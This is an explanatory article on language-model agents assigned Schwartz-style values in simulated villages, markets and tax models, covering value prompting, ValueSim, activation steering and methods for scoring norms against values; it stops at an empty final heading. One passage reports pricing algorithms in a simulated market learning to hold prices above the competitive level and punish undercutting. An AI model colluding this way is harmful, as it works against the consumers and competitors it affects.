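# Language-Model Agents with Assigned Values in Simulated Societies

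## What are these simulations, and what are they meant to find out?

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce more text, which lets it answer questions, follow instructions and play a role. Since about 2023, researchers have placed many such models together in simulated towns, markets and villages and let them interact. Some researchers also assign each member of the simulated society a set of values, such as caring for others or gaining power, and study what the society does under different rules. They hope to test norms, laws and policies this way before anyone tries them on people.

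A simulation might have twenty agents living in a village beside a lake. Ten have instructions saying that they prize benevolence, meaning the welfare of the people close to them, and the other ten have instructions saying that they prize power, meaning status and control over people and resources. Every day each agent decides how many fish to take, and the remaining fish breed overnight. The experimenter runs the village once with no rule, then again from the same start with a quota of two fish a day per agent and a fine for anyone who takes more. If the lake empties in the first run and lasts in the second, the quota seems to have worked in the simulation, but that may not be enough reason to recommend a similar one to real fishing villages.

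Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave each village of agents a shared fishery. The agents began with either an altruistic outlook (preserve the lake for later generations) or a selfish one (catch as much as possible while fish are plentiful). They could punish one another at some loss to themselves, see how their neighbours were faring, and vote on a common rule. The researchers then removed the vote and the ability to see how neighbours were faring, separately and together. Runs stopped at 50 rounds. Villages with neither ability lasted 16 rounds on average before the fish ran out or an agent starved, compared with 21 across all versions. Selfish villages that could vote but could not see how their neighbours were faring lasted 38 rounds.

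Much of the appeal of these simulations is that they allow experiments that can't be run in the real world, such as fishing the same lake to exhaustion twice to compare two quotas. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists simulations of political polarisation, universal basic income and hurricanes, and notes that such experiments would be unethical or impossible with human subjects. It recommends treating the results as hypotheses and pre-tests, to be followed by field experiments.

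### What happens in one step

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly receives a description of its situation, chooses an action or a message, and keeps some memory of what happened. The underlying model is called the agent's backbone model, and the choice of backbone matters a good deal. Gupta and colleagues ran the comparison above on DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which newer models have since surpassed. When agents could coordinate only by voting, GPT-4o villages lasted 17 rounds, while villages on the other two models averaged 32 rounds.

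Each day in the village, a program writes out what each agent can observe: the state of the lake, its own store of fish, and any messages from neighbours. The program adds notes from earlier days and the text that assigns the agent its values. The backbone model receives all of this and returns an action, such as catching three fish. Once every agent has chosen an action, the program applies the catches and fines, lets the fish breed, and stores a short note for each agent's next turn.

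The designs differ most in the agents' memory. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had agents hold conversations of about fifteen turns on subjects such as water limits for farmers. They kept a structured summary of each conversation because full transcripts would become too long for a model to take in. The summary includes an estimate of how the conversation shifted the agent's values, so the agent's memory is partly a model's interpretation of what happened.

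The backbone model does not change between steps. Two villagers with the same backbone differ only in the text they receive, so that text must be what makes one benevolent and the other power-hungry.

The quota is a norm, meaning a rule or shared expectation about what members of a group must, may or must not do. Sanctions and social pressure typically hold norms in place (Anagnou and Salge, 2026, *In Search of Machine Normativity*). A norm system is the whole set of norms in force in a society, including sanctions, so doubling the fine gives the village a different norm system even if the quota stays at two fish. Values, such as concern for other people's welfare, are broader than norms. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) describes them as goals that hold across situations, whereas norms usually concern particular actions.

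### Schwartz's ten values

Experimenters usually take the assigned values from the work of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human life: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive. He defines each value by the goal it expresses.

| Value | Goal | Higher-order value |
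|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people, and nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break social expectations | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
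| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so self-direction and universalism, at opposite ends of the table, are also neighbours. Neighbouring values are compatible. Power and achievement, for instance, are next to each other because the same action, such as winning a promotion, often serves both. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict, as dominating people does with protecting their welfare, and the two rarely go together. Two axes summarise the circle. One contrasts self-enhancement with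 self-transcendence, or one's own interests with those of others, and the other contrasts openness to change with conservation. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations.

According to the theory, everyone recognises all ten values, but people rank them differently. The ranking matters because most choices serve some values at the expense of others. This showed in a game in which ninety participants in Israel each divided real money with an unnamed partner. The cooperative choice was to keep the equivalent of one euro and give the partner eighty cents, which left the player with twenty cents less than the most they could have kept. Among players who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. In each of the other three groups, including the players who rated both values high, the rate was between 35% and 43%. The percentages are rough, since ninety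 people were split into four groups, but caring about others evidently did little to increase cooperation among players who also cared a great deal about power.

*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) assigns a value by asking the model to imagine being a person who greatly values power, for example, and then adding a definition. Such a prompt states one priority and leaves the other nine values to the model. This is a problem for a simulated village because many people have no single dominant value (up to 53% in human research that the paper cites).

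Norms also affect how much values show in behaviour. *The Human Values Scale* (2023), a booklet of findings from the European Social Survey, summarises a study of fifteen behaviours in 25 nations by Andrew Miles of the University of Toronto. Values predicted some behaviour in every country, and they predicted the most where people had the most personal freedom. Miles suggests that people in such countries have more room to act on their own motives. In the village, a large enough fine might make all twenty agents fish alike, whatever their values.

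### From answers to a value profile

A value profile is the relative importance that a person or agent gives to each value. Researchers usually measure it with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read descriptions of people, each a sentence or two long, and rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at ...". The descriptions don't name the values. Respondents who say they resemble somebody who wants to be rich and own expensive things are taken to value power, and those who say they resemble somebody who wants to help the people around them are taken to value benevolence.

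The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each other value. GESIS, a German social-science institute, explains the scoring. The analyst first turns the scale so that 6 means "very much like me", then averages the ratings for each value. The next step is centring, which means subtracting the respondent's average over all 21 portraits:

centred score = average rating for the value − average of all 21 ratings

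Suppose Ana scores 5.5 on benevolence, 4.5 on security and 2.5 on power, and her average over the whole questionnaire is 4. Subtracting that average gives centred scores of +1.5, +0.5 and −1.5. Piet gives lower ratings, with 4.5, 3.5 and 1.5 and an average of 3, but his centred scores are the same as Ana's. Mara rates nearly everything highly, with 5.5 for benevolence, 5 for security, 5.5 for power and an average of 5. Her benevolence rating is the same as Ana's, but her centred scores are +0.5, 0 and +0.5, so power ranks level with benevolence. Judging by the money game, Ana would probably show more restraint at the lake than Mara.

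Small differences between centred scores deserve little weight because most of the scores rest on two portraits. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives an average reliability of 0.57 for the ten scores in the 21-portrait version, where 1 would mean that the portraits for a value agreed perfectly. Large differences deserve more weight. Among 54,673 respondents in 29 countries in 2012, GESIS reports an average rating of 4.84 for the portrait of the helper and 3.10 for that of the person who wants to be rich. A village in which half the members put power first is a deliberate stress test and does not resemble an average European population.

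Other researchers start from the World Values Survey, which has covered more than 120 countries since 1981 (Center for Political Studies, *World Values Survey (WVS)*). The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places societies on two dimensions. The first, traditional versus secular-rational values, reflects the role of religious doctrine. The second, survival versus self-expression values, reflects how freely people plan their lives apart from obligations to kin.

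### Faithful agents and valid societies

Research on these simulations has to answer two separate questions. The first, value faithfulness, is whether agents behave as their assigned values predict, such as whether the villagers who prize power take more fish. The second, validation, is whether the simulation represents the real system well enough for its purpose, which here is helping researchers judge a norm system for real people.

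Without value faithfulness, a simulation's results can't be attributed to the values its agents were assigned. Finding that a quota restrained a village of supposed power-seekers shows nothing about power-seekers if the agents never sought power. Atif and colleagues, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B, found that more than half of their simulated people failed to express their assigned profiles from the outset.

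Yet perfectly faithful villagers would not show that the quota is good for people. How long the fish last depends on the lake as well as the villagers, and the experimenter invented the lake. Gupta and colleagues use a standard formula from fisheries economics. If R fish remain after the day's catch, in a lake that can hold K, the number of new fish is

r × R × (1 − R/K)

where r is the growth rate. Let the lake hold 800 fish, and let r be 0.2, the researchers' harsh setting. Fish multiply fastest when the lake is half full, and 400 fish then produce 0.2 × 400 × 0.5 = 40 more. Twenty villagers can take two each indefinitely. In the rich setting r is 0.6, the same 400 fish produce 120, and each villager can safely take six. A quota of two fish protects the poor lake; in the rich one it forbids two-thirds of a harmless catch. The villagers' values are the same in both cases. In a version with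 simple rule-following agents in place of language models, Gupta and colleagues found that altruistic groups did better in the harsh setting and selfish groups in the rich one, where excessive restraint could mean starvation.

*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticises the assumption that if individual agents interact in human-like ways, the collective result is valid. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) gives this problem its name, and calls for stronger evidence when a simulation is meant to explain or predict than when it is meant for exploration or a teaching game. Language models also introduce a problem of their own, because if one model plays all twenty villagers, they share its quirks, and adding villagers does not average those quirks out. For a similar reason, *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*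 (2025) questions whether large numbers of agents with little behavioural variety add much to our understanding of diverse populations.

A simulation also can't determine what counts as a good outcome. A quota may keep the lake full but still seem unfair to the villagers. Researchers have built measures of how well norms serve a given set of values, but somebody must first choose the values. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) treats this partly as a matter of who takes part. It opposes simulating populations without their participation. It also opposes using the results for consequential decisions without clear limits on how developers build, validate and deploy the simulations.

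### Simulating people and studying AI societies

Some researchers build such villages to study AI systems rather than people. AI systems already deal with one another, and their collective behaviour is worth understanding for its own sake. Anagnou and Salge give the example of pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues placed in a simulated market in 2020. The experiment was about the algorithms, so it didn't matter whether they resembled human shopkeepers. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the prices they settled on varied.

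The evidence a simulation needs depends on its aim. A simulation of people needs human data for comparison, ideally on how a similar community responded to a similar rule. A study of AI agents doesn't need human data, but its results should hold across backbone models and in settings like those where the agents will work. GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of language-model agents manage a shared renewable resource, could serve either aim. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recounts that most groups failed to preserve the resource. This failure is direct evidence about how agents of that generation share a resource, but it shows little about how fishers would respond to a quota until someone compares the agents with fishers.

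Anagnou and Salge propose tests for norms in AI societies that make no reference to human psychology. The researcher checks whether the agents' behaviour becomes more uniform, then removes their means of rewarding and punishing one another to see whether the uniformity disappears, and reruns the simulation to see whether the agents can settle on a different behaviour. Suppose every agent in a simulated fishing village takes two fish only because the backbone model tends to produce moderate numbers. By this standard the village would have no norm, since the agents' reactions to one another never sustained the habit.

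The role of assigned values also depends on the simulation's aim. Researchers simulating a particular human population have to assign values, or the agents will not represent that population. When AI itself is the subject, Anagnou and Salge object that giving the agents motives hides the ones the models bring from their training. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) nonetheless assign values because they want to know which ones a society of AI agents needs to survive. Their agents share resources in a simulated community called CIVA and do not play human roles.

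## How did researchers test norms against values before language models?

Before language models, programmers wrote the decision rules of simulated agents by hand. Researchers in normative multiagent systems, a branch of AI that studies interacting programs and the rules that govern them, used these agents to work out what it means for a norm to serve a value, and settled on judging a norm by its results. For example, a fishing quota serves benevolence to the degree that villages under the quota end up in states that rank high by the standard of benevolence.

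In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a formula. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions leading from one state to the next. For a given value, they score each pair of states from −1 to 1 by how much better or worse the second state is than the first. A norm changes where actions lead. For example, a 20% income tax changes how much money a worker has after payday. The norm's alignment with the value is the average score over every step of every path the society could take under the norm. There are usually too many paths to list, so the researchers sample some at random.

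They tried the formula on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earn 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 9 and the other player nothing. The researchers compared no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that took 3 from earnings of 6 and 5 from earnings of 9. They sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds. One definition of equality required only a small relative gap between the players. Under that definition, the progressive tax did best when one player always made the same move and the other chose at random. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because it shrinks both players' earnings in the same proportion. Under another definition, which counted equality only if the player's own earnings did not suffer, usually none of the three stood out.

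The best tax therefore depended on the definition of equality. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) notes that income inequality alone has many measures, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index.

### Two taxes in a village of four

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, score where a society ends up instead of each step along the way. For every value v, the designer writes a function f that gives each state a score from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). The alignment of a norm system N with the value is then

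alignment(N, v) = E[ f(final state of a run under N) ]

where E is the expected value, which researchers estimate by averaging over many simulated runs. To compare two norm systems, they subtract one alignment from the other:

relative alignment(N₁ against N₂, v) = alignment(N₁, v) − alignment(N₂, v)

In an invented village, four people pay part of their earnings into a pot and divide it equally. They are choosing between a tax of 25% and one of 50%. The village would earn 160 coins under the lower tax but 120 under the higher one, because people would work less.

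The village's equality score is based on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. For four people, the coefficient is the sum of the six pairwise differences in income, divided by four times the total income. Montes and Sierra convert it to a score with the formula 1 − 2 × Gini. The achievement score is based on the village's output. If the village could earn at most 200 coins, the formula 2 × output/200 − 1 gives a score on the same scale.

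| | Light tax (25%) | Heavy tax (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before tax | 16, 16, 32, 96 | 12, 12, 24, 72 |
| Each person's share of the pot | 10 | 15 |
| Final incomes | 22, 22, 34, 82 | 21, 21, 27, 51 |
| Gini coefficient | 192/640 = 0.3 | 96/480 = 0.2 |
| Equality score | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Achievement score | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The relative alignment of the light tax against the heavy one is −0.2 for equality and +0.4 for achievement. To pick a tax, the village has to decide how much weight to give each value. With equal weights, the light tax scores 0.5 and the heavy tax 0.4. With a weight of 0.8 on equality and 0.2 on achievement, the heavy tax scores 0.52 and the light tax 0.44. The preference switches when the weight on equality passes two-thirds, but the simulation provides no basis for choosing that weight.

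All four people are poorer under the heavy tax, including the two poorest, who end up with 21 coins instead of 22. The Gini coefficient doesn't capture this because it depends only on relative gaps. A village that cared mainly about its poorest members would need a different formula and would choose the light tax. The figures in the table come from a single run. If earnings varied with the weather, the researcher would simulate each tax several hundred times and average the scores.

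Montes and Sierra tested tax rules against two values, equality and fairness, in a simulated society of 200 agents, ten of whom always tried to evade tax. A search program varied the tax rates, the division of the tax revenue, the chance of catching evaders and the size of the fine, and tested each combination on 500 runs of ten steps. The best rules for equality scored 0.95 on equality but −0.28 on fairness, which the researchers defined as evaders ending up in the poorest fifth. In a sample run under these rules, most of the evaders became the richest members of society. The best rules for fairness scored 0.93 on that value and 0.60 on equality. The researchers then searched for rules that maximized the lower of the two scores, and found a set that scored 0.74 on both. This method avoids setting weights, but it always gives priority to whichever value scores lower. *Multi-Value Alignment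 in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) extends the search to several values at once, including those of different groups.

The same method can show how much each norm in a system contributes. Montes and Sierra divided the improvement over the starting state among the four norms using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Equality rose by 0.61 under the rules that best promoted it. Tax collection contributed 0.50 of the 0.61, and fines contributed 0.01.

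### What the score leaves out

If a designer scores only the final state, a village that starves in its fifth year and recovers by its tenth can score as well as one that never went hungry. Montes and Sierra point out that the designer could instead score every state and take the average or the minimum.

Averaging the changes between states, as Sierra and colleagues did, gives a score of 0 to a norm that keeps a good situation unchanged. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies a version of that formula to a self-driving car. A car that always drives slowly and stays safe scores 0 for safety because its situation never improves, while one that drives fast when conditions are safe scores about −0.22. The ranking is sensible, but a reader who saw only the 0 might think that driving slowly did nothing for safety. Barez and Torr acknowledge that their formalism had not been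 tested empirically.

Some researchers skip the simulation and write a function that specifies how far each norm promotes each value, an approach that *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* discusses. Montes and Sierra object that researchers give no further justification for these functions, whereas a simulation bases the score on outcomes. But those outcomes depend on how well the agents are modeled. In the tax model, the agents made no decisions, since evaders always evaded and everyone else always paid. Montes and Sierra expect the best rules to change once agents decide for themselves whether to comply.

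### Agents with hand-written values

Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues (2024) report in *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems* that agent-based modellers who want their agents to have values mostly use psychological theories such as Schwartz's, because these have the most data behind them. They add that building values explicitly into such models was still uncommon. One obstacle is that Schwartz's values are abstract, while a program must specify exactly which actions serve a value such as power, and by how much.

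In *Simulations with Values*, Heidari, Jensen and Dignum (2018) wrote such a program to simulate a fishing village whose residents choose jobs, donate to the council and hold events. Every agent gives each value an importance from 0 to 100, within limits that reproduce Schwartz's circle. In the researchers' preferred settings, neighbouring values differ by at most 20 points and opposite values add up to between 90 and 110. An agent with 70 for universalism must therefore have between 20 and 40 for power.

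The program also keeps a "water tank" for each value. The tank drains by 5 points at every step and refills when the agent does something that serves the value. The agent turns to the value with the highest priority, where

priority = 100 × (importance − tank level) / importance

If power has an importance of 80 and its tank stands at 40, its priority is 50. If universalism has an importance of 30 and its tank stands at 24, its priority is 20. The agent therefore looks for an action that serves power. The tanks of important values refill more slowly, so the agent must serve those values more often. A diagram called a value tree links each value to actions through more concrete values. For donations, power leads to wealth and then to keeping one's money, while universalism leads to equality and then to giving.

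Heidari and colleagues compared a simulated village with power set at 80 and universalism at 30 to one with power at 20 and universalism at 70. In the high-universalism village, residents often donated and took nearly all the fishing jobs, and the large catch kept the fish factory hiring. The high-power village held as many commercial events as the program allowed. It had fewer fishers, so the factory had fewer jobs and more people worked outside the village.

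A simulation can reveal indirect effects like this one, in which values affected fishing and fishing affected factory jobs. But universalists became fishers because the researchers had listed fishing among the jobs that serve universalism, reasoning that fishers like to connect with nature. If they had listed it only under wealth, most of the fishers would probably have been in the power-minded village instead. The researchers checked whether the behaviour made sense given the theory, but did not compare it with a real village.

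Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, compared hand-written agents with people in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Mercuur and colleagues found that agents with both values and norms produced group results within the 95% confidence interval for human behaviour more often than the other agent models they tested. Values accounted for the stable part of the agents' behaviour, and norms for the part that changed. The result favours combining the two, at least in a small game with few possible moves, but a match in group results doesn't show that individual agents decide as people do.

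### Exanna: giving reasons for breaking a norm

People who break a norm often explain themselves, and a good explanation can spare them a sanction. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) built this idea into a framework called Exanna. They simulated a pandemic in which 200 agents moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital, and chose whether to wear a mask. They gave half of the agents health as their only value and the other half freedom, defined as following their own preferences.

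An agent combines its values by multiplying an action's payoff under each value by that value's weight and adding the results. It also adds payoffs for the place and for other agents' reactions. For a freedom-minded agent who dislikes masks, wearing one has a payoff of −1. Being in the hospital adds 0.5 because masks are expected there, so wearing one totals −0.5, compared with +0.5 for going without. Disapproval from the agents it meets can still lead it to wear one.

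The agents learn if-then rules from experience, such as "if there is no infection risk and the other person is a colleague, no mask is needed." An Exanna agent gives the conditions of such a rule as its reason for acting, leaving out private facts that are irrelevant to its own values and the listener's. The listener adds the new information to its beliefs, works out what it would have done in the same situation, and accepts the reason if the first agent did the same.

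Tzeng and colleagues compared a society of Exanna agents with one whose agents shared everything they knew and another whose agents shared their full decision rules. They ran each society ten times for 30,000 steps. Exanna agents accepted 60% of the reasons they heard, compared with 58% in each of the other societies. Their average payoff, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 0.70, compared with 0.59 when agents shared everything and 0.62 when they shared full rules. Exanna agents withheld a quarter of their private information, while the others withheld almost none.

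The effect on acceptance was two percentage points, which people living in such a society would hardly notice. The researchers call it large, but it is large only relative to the tiny variation between runs. The gain in privacy follows from the design, since only Exanna agents were told to withhold anything. The more informative finding is that withholding information did not make agents worse at justifying themselves. This may depend on two simplifications that the researchers acknowledge: agents could tell which values others held, and there were only two values.

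Some norms (rules that at least 90% of agents came to follow) emerged only in the Exanna society. One was to wear a mask in the hospital when meeting a colleague who values freedom. This rule is readable in the program's output, and it is slightly strange.

### Values as motives and as criteria

Researchers used values to judge the outcome in the tax model and to drive the residents' behavior in Heidari's village. Policy-making involves both, because a policy-maker tries to improve the world according to some values and the people subject to the policy respond according to their own. For this reason, *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem* (Perello-Moragues and Noriega, 2019) proposed policy-making as a standard test problem for research on values in AI, much as chess had been for research on reasoning.

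Noriega and Plaza (2022) use a city's water supply as an example in *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design*. Each simulated household has an income, members, appliances and a value profile. A household acts, for example by buying a water-saving toilet, only when it has the opportunity, the means and the motivation, and its motivation depends partly on its values. The city combines measures such as higher prices for heavy users, subsidies for efficient appliances and an information campaign. It also has to define its own values in measurable terms, so it might define sustainability as a 15% cut in domestic water use over five years.

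Noriega and Plaza would then assess each policy in three ways. Effectiveness is how far it achieves the agreed goals, adequacy is whether its side effects are tolerable, and acceptability is how well it fits the values of the households and other parties. A steep price rise could meet the 15% target and still be unacceptable to most households. Separate results are more useful to a city than a single total, which could hide a conflict like this.

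The double role of values can also bias the test. If the modeller fills the city with households that prize universalism, almost any conservation policy will look effective, because the residents already want what it is meant to achieve. A fair test would run the same policy on populations with different value profiles, ideally including one based on a survey of the actual city.

Perello-Moragues and Noriega also assume, for convenience, that outcomes are what matter and that different values can be measured on a common scale. Someone who thinks cutting off a household's water is wrong whatever it achieves would reject the first assumption. Researchers have nevertheless applied the approach to contested policy questions. Osman describes a simulation of policies that experts had sorted by whether they discriminate against the poor. In the simulation, the discriminatory policies led to greater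 inequality.

### When values and norms drift apart

Noriega and Plaza's city tests a policy against values specified in advance. In real societies, members come and go, opinions shift and rules become outdated. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) consider how to keep values and norms aligned under these conditions in systems where people act together with software agents that represent them. Such a system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values, so that members can follow both at once.

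A fishing village would leave equilibrium if, for instance, the fish recovered and the old quota kept families poor for no benefit. It could return to equilibrium by changing the quota (norm revision) or by having members reconsider what matters to them (value reflection). Ajmeri and colleagues think that near-equilibrium can be enough for a system to work well, and that some disobedience may be desirable.

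Ajmeri and colleagues set out a research agenda and report no experiment. Much of the agenda concerns measurements they say are missing. Researchers usually record how many members comply with a norm and what enforcement costs. Ajmeri and colleagues also want measures that separate compliance out of conviction from compliance out of fear, show how far norms promote or demote values, and track misalignment over time. Montes and Sierra's alignment score partly provides the second measure, but only after a designer has written a formula for the value. Real members' values are often hidden, so researchers have to infer them from behaviour.

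A large enough fine can make villagers fish alike whatever their values, so a quota they follow out of fear may look the same, while it is enforced, as one they follow out of conviction. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) formally distinguishes an agent's outward compliance with a group's norms from the compatibility of those norms with the agent's own values. It represents those values as minimum acceptable levels, one for each value. An observer still needs some way to find out what those levels are.

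Ajmeri and colleagues also call for models of tipping points, where a gradual change in values makes a norm collapse suddenly, or a successful norm makes a lasting change to people's values. Hand-written agents such as Heidari's cannot show a norm changing values unless the programmer adds a rule for how values change.

### What changes with a language model

Hand-written agents can do only what a programmer has coded. Exanna's agents choose whether to wear a mask, and Heidari's villagers choose from a fixed list of jobs. A programmer also has to code each new norm. Before a village could try the rule "take no more than your household needs", for example, someone would have to write a formula for need.

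Researchers can give a language-model agent that sentence unchanged. The agent can estimate what its household needs, ask the neighbours for an exception, or propose a different rule that nobody programmed. It may not need a value tree either, since its training text already connects values with actions in many ways. This could save researchers a great deal of work when they test many norms, including unfamiliar ones, and allow responses they had not thought of.

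Researchers who switch to language models lose decision rules they can inspect. Montes and Sierra describe agents with explicit value reasoning as transparent and easy to explain, though they require a lot of hand-encoded information. A researcher who wants to know why so many of Heidari's universalists fish can look at the value tree, move fishing to another branch and run the simulation again. A language model instructed to prize universalism might also choose to fish. If the researcher asks why, the model will produce a reason, but that reason is more generated text and may have little to do with what led to the choice.

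## How is a value profile given to a language-model agent?

To give a villager the values of Ana, who puts benevolence well above power, a researcher can most simply use value prompting, which adds her value profile to the backbone model's input text without changing the model. The researcher can also adjust the model's internal activity while it runs, train it further, or build a program around it that calculates with values. These methods take more work than prompting and have not always produced more faithful agents.

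### One person in four prompts

| Form of prompt | Ana's profile |
|---|---|
| One sentence | You greatly value benevolence, meaning the welfare of the people close to you. |
| List of scores | From 1 (not important) to 6 (very important), you rate benevolence 5.5, security 4.5, power 2.5, and so on for the other seven values. |
| Completed questionnaire | Helping the people around you: very much like me. Being loyal to friends: like me. Living somewhere safe: like me. Having a state that protects its citizens: somewhat like me. Being in charge: a little like me. Being rich: not like me. |
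| Life story | You left school early to look after your grandmother, and you still cook for two neighbours. You keep some savings in case of a bad winter. When the harbour office offered to make you manager, you said no. |

The one-sentence form is the most common, but it can fail if it is too short. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) describes a test that added the bare name of a value, such as "universalism", to questions from Schwartz's questionnaire. Names of unrelated values changed the answers more than the name of the relevant one did. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, got answers much closer to human data with a prompt they call Value Anchoring. Yehudai and colleagues have since used a 40-portrait questionnaire and several tests of behaviour to check prompts that name one value.

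Even a well-worded sentence leaves most of the profile unspecified. Ten values can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and 362,880 of those rankings put benevolence first. The sentence in the table describes Mara as well as Ana, although Mara rates power as highly as benevolence and, judging by the money game, would probably cooperate less. If the backbone model interprets "benevolent" as "benevolent and uninterested in power", the people in the village will therefore be unusually cooperative. Another backbone may infer different unstated values, so the same assigned value could produce a different population.

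A full list of scores closes this gap, but it contains no rule for working out which values a situation involves, so the model has to supply one. People don't express all ten values at once. A decision about fishing might involve only benevolence, power and security, and we can tell from Ana's ranking which of these should take priority. *PICACO* (2025), which describes a method for prompting with several values at once, uses sets of four because the ten conflict too much to appear together in one response.

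One advantage of completed questionnaires is that they can come from real people. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes a study whose participants rated 57 portraits, which gave centred scores on 19 narrower values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) assigns each question in the World Values Survey to one of Schwartz's ten values and averages the answers, so that every respondent becomes a list of ten numbers. But if a researcher pastes a completed questionnaire into the prompt and then tests the agent on the same questions, the agent can copy the answers, so a fair test needs questions that the prompt left out.

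### ValueSim: values inferred from a life story

Du, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *ValueSim*, ran such a test with life stories. They took the World Values Survey answers of 100 people and told a language model to turn each person's roughly 232 answers into a story addressed to "you", leaving nothing out. The backbone model then read the story with a new survey question three times, focusing once on the person's beliefs and reasoning, once on feelings, and once on habits and circumstances. Each reading produced an answer and an explanation, and a fourth call to the model weighed the three and gave the final answer.

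With DeepSeek-V3 as the backbone, ValueSim matched the person's actual answer on 50% of the new questions. The model matched 44% when given all 232 answers as a plain list and 47% when given only the three most relevant ones. Guessing would have matched 19%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, the figures were 45% for ValueSim, 30% for the full list and 40% for the three most relevant answers.

The story seems to help less than the three readings. When Du and colleagues kept the readings but replaced the story with the plain answers, DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better (52% against 51%), and so did Llama-3.1-8B. The story helped the other two models by four and seven percentage points. It also reduced the average size of the errors for all four models, though only barely for Llama.

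A life story gives an agent memories and circumstances to reason from, which a list of scores does not, but it gives the researcher less control. The story doesn't state a power score such as 2.5, so changing that score means rewriting part of the life and hoping that the model infers the intended value. The story also includes the person's country, age and education, which may bring in stereotypes. The model that writes the stories also makes mistakes. In one published story, about a Hungarian born in 1973, a single sentence describes the person as both belonging to no labour union and being actively involved in one. Du and colleagues acknowledge that more natural stories leave more room for invention.

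### Comparing two prompts

A researcher with two candidate wordings needs a way to choose between them. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, propose a procedure with four steps:

1. A value detector, which is a program trained to recognise values in text, labels the values already present in each of 1,000 short dialogues.
2. The language model continues every dialogue, once for each of the ten values, with a prompt that asks for a reply in line with that value.
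3. The detector labels the values again, this time with the reply included.
4. The researcher counts how often the requested value was gained, retained, lost, or absent both before and after.

The counts then go into a score:

score = gained + retained − lost − 0.5 × absent

Of the 1,000 dialogues, 373 expressed benevolence at the start. The lowest possible score is −686.5, if all 373 lose it and none of the other 627 gain it, and the highest is 1,000. With a neutral prompt, which asked only for a short reply, 261 dialogues gained benevolence, 318 retained it, 55 lost it and 366 never expressed it. The score is 261 + 318 − 55 − 183 = 341, or 0.61 after rescaling so that the lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 1. The prompt that named benevolence scored 662.5, or 0.80.

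Naming the value raised the average score across all ten values from 0.57 to 0.83. Self-direction rose the most, from 0.39 to 0.85, and conformity the least, from 0.44 to 0.54. Abbo and Belpaeme used a small, now old model, Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, but the procedure works with any model.

The score depends heavily on the detector, which reached only 0.66 on a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. The score also measures only the requested value. A reply that expressed benevolence and power equally would count as a complete success for benevolence, so a prompt could score well and still give Ana the wrong profile. Abbo and Belpaeme suggest measuring the effect on the other values as a next step.

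### Adjusting the model while it runs

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. In activation steering, researchers collect pairs of replies, one that strongly expresses a value and one that doesn't, and work out the typical difference between their activations. They then add this difference, the steering vector v, whenever the model writes:

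new activations = old activations + α × v

The number α sets the strength, and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes adding the vectors for several values together. The sum is closer to a profile than a single vector is.

Researchers have to choose α and the layer of the model to adjust. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) tried many settings of both and picked the ones that gave the highest questionnaire scores, but those settings may not work best in a simulated village. A vector for benevolence may also shift other values, which *Steering Geometry* (2026) sets out to measure.

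### Training a profile into the model

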